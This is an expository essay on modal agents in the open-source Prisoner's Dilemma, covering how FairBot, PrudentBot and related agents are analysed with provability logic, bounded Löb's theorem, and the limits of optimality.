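M's move against itself is □□⊥, so M defects. According to Arbital, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with itself. That is true of the real PrudentBot, but M does the opposite in both cases.

### Tables, substitution and tableaux

Substitution is quicker than a table when an equation has the form p ↔ □B(p). It also works when other letters remain in the formula, so unlike a table of a single match, it can show that two definitions, such as those of the Payorian and the original FairBot, give the same agent.

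Substitution becomes laborious with several boxes, because an equation with k boxes leads to k smaller equations, each of which must be solved the same way. If none of the boxes is inside another, an equation with five boxes leads to 120 equations without boxes. A table for the same equation needs at most six rows.

The table also shows that a match whose equations contain N distinct boxed formulas has a solution with boxes nested at most N deep. A useful bound is much harder to get from the substitution proof, because the number of boxes can grow very quickly as one solution is substituted into the next equation.

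A tableau is a proof by contradiction in the form of a tree. To prove a formula, we assume it fails at some world and work out what else must hold. If □A fails at a world, A must fail at some lower world. If "A or B" holds, the tree splits into two cases. When every case ends in a contradiction, GL proves the formula.

For matches between known agents, a proof with Kripke frames can take more work than a table. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* has to go four worlds deep to prove that two FairBots cooperate, and two worlds deep with the Payorian definition. Either match takes only two rows of a table.

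Tableaux are better for claims about arbitrary opponents, because those claims contain letters and a single chain of levels can give the wrong answer. An example is

□(□p → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p)

This formula holds at every level of every chain, whatever values p and q have. But it fails at a world with two unconnected worlds below it if q is false at one, and q is true and p is false at the other, so GL doesn't prove it. A tableau can find this counterexample because it allows branching.

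The difference also affects computing time. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with input size, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. The post raises the question of whether this matters for formulas as short as those in a match.

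The general difficulty of deciding GL formulas doesn't affect the matches themselves, because their solved equations contain no propositional letters. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, reports that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for letterless formulas of GL, although the problem is already PSPACE-complete with one letter. *Modelling of logical systems by means of their fragments* (2025) connects the letterless case to chains, since GL proves the same letterless formulas as the logic of linearly ordered worlds. However, *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) shows that letterless formulas are still hard to decide in interpretability logic, which extends GL to statements about how theories relate to one another.

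Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the 2014 paper's authors, wrote a program that computes the outcome of a match from the agents' formulas, and the team used it to check the paper's results. Researchers later extended the program to another kind of proof-based agent. Its output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, so they rechecked the proof and found a mistake.

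## What the computed outcome leaves out

The last row of a table gives the moves of agents that can search for proofs forever. If FairBot were an ordinary program, it would eventually find a proof in every match where the table has it cooperate. Where the table has it defect, as against DefectBot, no proof exists, so the program would search forever and never move. A program that has to answer needs a limit on its search, and it isn't obvious that the table still gives the right moves with that limit.

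### Searches with a limit

LaVictoire treats the idealization as harmless because Löb's theorem and the other tools have versions for proofs of limited length. LaVictoire argues that, with suitable limits, all the theorems hold for programs one could run. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves this for FairBotₖ, a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters.

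The usual proof of Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly when proof length is limited, because it infers □□A from □A without accounting for length. A proof that a proof exists can be longer than the original and may exceed the limit. Andrew Critch proved a version that accounts for the lengths. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose the theory proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then, if f grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

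How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof must be to show that another proof exists. If its length grows only in proportion to the other proof's length, f must outgrow every multiple of log k. The proof system must also allow abbreviations and be able to write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.

To apply this to FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. So f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k, and FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for every large enough k. The logarithm appears because a single argument of fixed length covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k means writing k down, which takes about log k characters. The whole proof therefore fits within the k-character limit once k is large enough.

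In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

The result extends to two different programs with different limits, as long as each allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Under the same assumption about proof lengths, an extra allowance of seven times the square of that code's length is enough. Both programs then cooperate once their limits pass some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the threshold. Critch and his coauthors list extending the 2014 team's program to report how long each proof search has to be as an open problem.

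Bounded Löb's theorem shows that certain proofs exist and are short, so it is much less useful when a match depends on a proof search failing. One example is FairBot's match against the agent that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, which reverses FairBot's rule and cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Let p be FairBot's move and q be CUPOD's, so that p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p.

| Level | □q | □¬p | p | q |
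|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | F |
| 1 | F | F | F | T |

Both boxed formulas are now false, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the same happens with limited proof searches, but couldn't prove it. They would need to show that one program's search reaches its limit without finding a proof, and that the other program can't prove this within its own limit.

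PrudentBot faces a similar difficulty, because its second test against FairBot needs a proof that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Whether a bounded PrudentBot exists is another of their open problems, and they are unsure whether existing results in logic are enough to give bounded versions of all modal agents. Their position is much more cautious than the claim from 2014.

The computed outcome also leaves out running time. Checking every string of up to k characters takes time exponential in k. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two FairBots that tried the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. This helps when the programmers know which proof to expect. Critch and colleagues suggest that heuristic search could help in other cases.

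### Opponents without a modal formula

A table needs a modal formula for each player, and many programs don't have one, such as CliqueBot, which compares source code. Another example is an agent that cooperates with Y if it can prove both that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. Whether Y is unexploitable depends on every possible opponent, and GL cannot express "for every opponent". LaVictoire lists the study of such agents as an open problem.

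What holds against all modal opponents can fail against the rest. JustBot (JB) cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot:

JB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

This is the same condition that FairBot uses, so JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. Every modal agent therefore makes the same move against both. If a modal agent defected while JustBot cooperated with it, it would do the same to FairBot, which is impossible. But a program that isn't a modal agent can exploit JustBot by cooperating with one particular FairBot, recognized by its code, and defecting against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with that FairBot, so JustBot cooperates and the program defects. Someone who tested JustBot only against modal agents would wrongly conclude that it was unexploitable.

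FairBot is unexploitable even by programs outside the class, since PA proves nothing false. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different theories. LaVictoire notes that a FairBot searching for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with one searching in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Each theory contains PA, so a proof in PA that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. But the FairBot with the false axiom is exploitable, because it cooperates with an agent whose formula is □⊥, and that agent defects.

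Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. Oesterheld's 2022 note considers a match between a proof-searching FairBot and the simulator that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies its move. Suppose the FairBot's search is limited, so that the simulator can run it. If the FairBot finds a proof that the simulator is certain to cooperate, it cooperates, and the simulator then cooperates too, whether by copying that move or outright. So the statement "the simulator is certain to cooperate" is true if it has a short enough proof, and by bounded Löb's theorem it has one. Oesterheld shows that this pair is also a program equilibrium.

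Agents that randomize can still use proofs about probabilities. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When the limits on the proof search are large and q is at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

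### Why there is no best agent

Even if we knew the outcome of every match between modal agents, we still wouldn't know which agent to submit. No agent does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any agent X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other agent. That opponent has to recognize X's code, and modal agents can't read code, so this argument doesn't rule out a best agent among modal agents.

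TrollBot (TB) shows that modal agents can be spiteful as well. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

TB(X) ↔ □X(DB)

CooperateBot passes this test. FairBot, PrudentBot and every other agent that plays sensibly against DefectBot fail it, because they defect. Arbital leaves as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ is true, so it cooperates with itself if and only if □□⊥ is true. Since □□⊥ is false, TrollBot defects against itself.

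The same trick works for any two modal agents X and Y that behave differently against some modal agent W. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. X's move settles at some level k, so PA+k proves that X cooperates with W. An agent that cooperates exactly when PA+k proves that its opponent cooperates with W will then cooperate with X and defect against Y. If X defects against W and Y cooperates, the agent can look for a proof of defection instead.

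Nobody would expect to meet TrollBot, but more ordinary-looking opponents also cause problems. PrudentBot does not dominate FairBot, although Arbital states that it does. The double-box agent, whose formula is □□Q, is a counterexample. It and PrudentBot defect against each other, while it and FairBot both cooperate because nothing in their equations ever becomes false. FairBot therefore does better against this opponent. FairBot doesn't dominate PrudentBot either, because PrudentBot does better against CooperateBot. No rank-0 agent can both exploit CooperateBot and achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

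A more basic obstacle is that a modal agent can only look so far up the levels. LaVictoire illustrates this with a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K:

WFBᴷ(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFBᴷ))

WaitFairBot is a FairBot that searches in PA+K, except that it also defects at levels 0 to K whatever its opponent does. Take K = 1 and let it play FairBot. If w is WaitFairBot's move and p is FairBot's, the equations are

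w ↔ ¬□□⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p)

p ↔ □w

| Level | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □(¬□⊥ → p) | □w | w | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T | F | T |
| 1 | F | T | T | F | F | F |
| 2 | F | F | F | F | F | F |

FairBot and WaitFairBot both defect. FairBot defects at level 1 because WaitFairBot defected at level 0, and by the time WaitFairBot would otherwise cooperate, FairBot's defection at level 1 makes it defect. Against CooperateBot, WaitFairBot's boxed condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊤), which is always true. WaitFairBot's move is then ¬□□⊥, which is true, so both cooperate.

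A FairBot that searched in PA+2 would cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but not with one that has a larger K. LaVictoire states that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. The paper only sketches a proof, in a footnote, because the full proof made the section too long.

If a modal agent X defects against DefectBot from level n upwards, and K is at least n, then WaitFairBot never cooperates with X. At levels 0 to K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. X's move at level K depends only on lower levels, so X defects against WaitFairBot there, as it would against DefectBot. Since ¬□ᴷ⊥ holds at level K, the formula ¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFBᴷ) fails there. Therefore □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFBᴷ)) fails at every higher level, and WaitFairBot defects at those levels too.

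The footnote is meant to show the stronger result that X also defects, but this isn't always true. For example, an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot will defect against DefectBot, but it cooperates with every WaitFairBot and gets the worst payoff each time.

LaVictoire leaves open the possibility of some form of optimality. PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one would expect to meet, and a slightly larger class of agents might avoid some of these obstacles. But nobody has defined which opponents one would expect to meet, so the claim about PrudentBot is hard to test.

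### Other games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and proofs let them achieve it. In matching pennies, by contrast, for any finite list of opponents there is a modal agent that beats them all. Alex Mennen's *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* uses this to show that the version played by modal agents has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching. Choosing an agent at random doesn't help. There are only countably many modal agents, so some finite list contains the chosen one with probability as close to 1 as you like, and the other player can submit an agent that beats the whole list. Letting the agents themselves randomize restores an equilibrium, since each can play heads half the time.

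With more than two players, groups can change their plans together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group can do better for its members by switching together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, but the version with modal agents does, for example FairBot against PrudentBot. In Mennen's three-player counterexample, pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. Whatever the plan, two pirates can agree to take the third one's share, and reading each other's code doesn't prevent this.

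Even in two-player games, mutual cooperation may not be the best outcome. Mennen changes the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing, while mutual cooperation still pays 2 each. Two PrudentBots get 2 each. Players who randomize independently can average at most about 3.29 each. They could average 5 each by letting chance decide who exploits whom, and they can arrange this if each picks a modal agent at random from a suitable set.

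Making that arrangement an equilibrium is harder, because each player would rather submit DefectBot. Mennen finds an equilibrium in which each player gets 5, but it uses agents of unbounded rank. If the agents themselves don't randomize, no equilibrium with bounded rank gives either player more than 2. Mennen isn't sure how to interpret this, and I don't think the result clearly favors either side, because the framework can express the good outcome, but only with infinitely many increasingly complicated agents.

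### Proofs as conditionals

LaVictoire presents provability as a way to reason about questions like "what would they do if I did this?". Two agents from Critch and colleagues include such a conditional directly in their test, and the fixed-point theorem shows what happens to it. Below, P stands for the agent's own cooperation and Q for its opponent's.

CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", so P ↔ □(P → Q). Substituting ⊤ for P on the right gives □Q, which is FairBot's condition, so the conditional makes no difference when proof searches are unlimited.

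DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates:

P ↔ ¬□(P → ¬Q)

DIMCID is equivalent to DefectBot and defects even against CooperateBot, although its rule looks like a sensible precaution. Replacing the whole boxed formula □(P → ¬Q) with ⊤ makes the right-hand side ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for P inside the box then gives ¬□(⊥ → ¬Q), which is equivalent to ¬□⊤ and therefore to ⊥.

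The conditional P → ¬Q is true whenever P is false. If DIMCID can prove that it will defect, it can therefore prove that its cooperation implies anything, including its opponent's defection, and so it defects. By Löb's theorem, this makes its defection provable. A person who asks what would happen if they cooperated doesn't mean a conditional that is true just because they won't cooperate.

The same argument works with limited searches, since a short proof that DIMCID defects leads to a slightly longer proof of the conditional. For large limits, Critch and colleagues' version of Löb's theorem implies that DIMCID defects against CooperateBot, although they give the outcome as mutual cooperation. The theorem also settles the match between DIMCID and the bounded FairBot, which they list as open. DIMCID defects, and so does FairBot, because it is unexploitable.

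### Disagreement about the method's value

LaVictoire answers "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether the 2014 paper's results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Real agents rarely get a perfectly reliable copy of each other's source code, and the computations might be intractably long even for the bounded versions. LaVictoire also doesn't consider it straightforward to apply the results to governments and companies, and takes the theorems to show that a better decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

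A commenter on Arbital's page is more pessimistic about where the research could lead. They think the evidence points away from "any deeply useful form of optimality" for modal agents, and value the agents' matches mainly as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts in decision theory. They had moved on to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time, because these allow more than provability logic does. A reader who replied to Mennen's post also prefers to study decision theory with logical inductors, because of problems like the ones Mennen describes, and isn't sure the subject is worth developing further.

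Critch and colleagues think agents that read each other's code deserve more study, partly because people are so bad at predicting what these agents do. If the designers of two programs can't foresee the result of a single match, it makes little sense to assume they have reached an equilibrium. Critch and colleagues also think that two institutions that each cooperate unless they can predict the other's defection should adopt a policy more like FairBot's before opening their procedures to each other. Otherwise both may end up defecting, as two CUPODs do.

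The case for studying programs seems stronger than the case for studying institutions. The theorems apply to programs that search for proofs, while an institution's policies and culture would have to serve as a formal theory. Critch and colleagues offer a sample document that two institutions could sign to trigger cooperation, but they base it on a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem that they only conjecture to exist.

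Some recent work has players read an opponent's code without proving anything about it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use FairBot as their standard example of a program whose move depends on its opponent's program. Because no general method can verify arbitrary programs, they have a language model read the opponent's code and repeatedly revise its own player's code in response. They report that this works on several small coordination games and on Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative grid-world task. But a language model can misread a program, so these players don't inherit FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.
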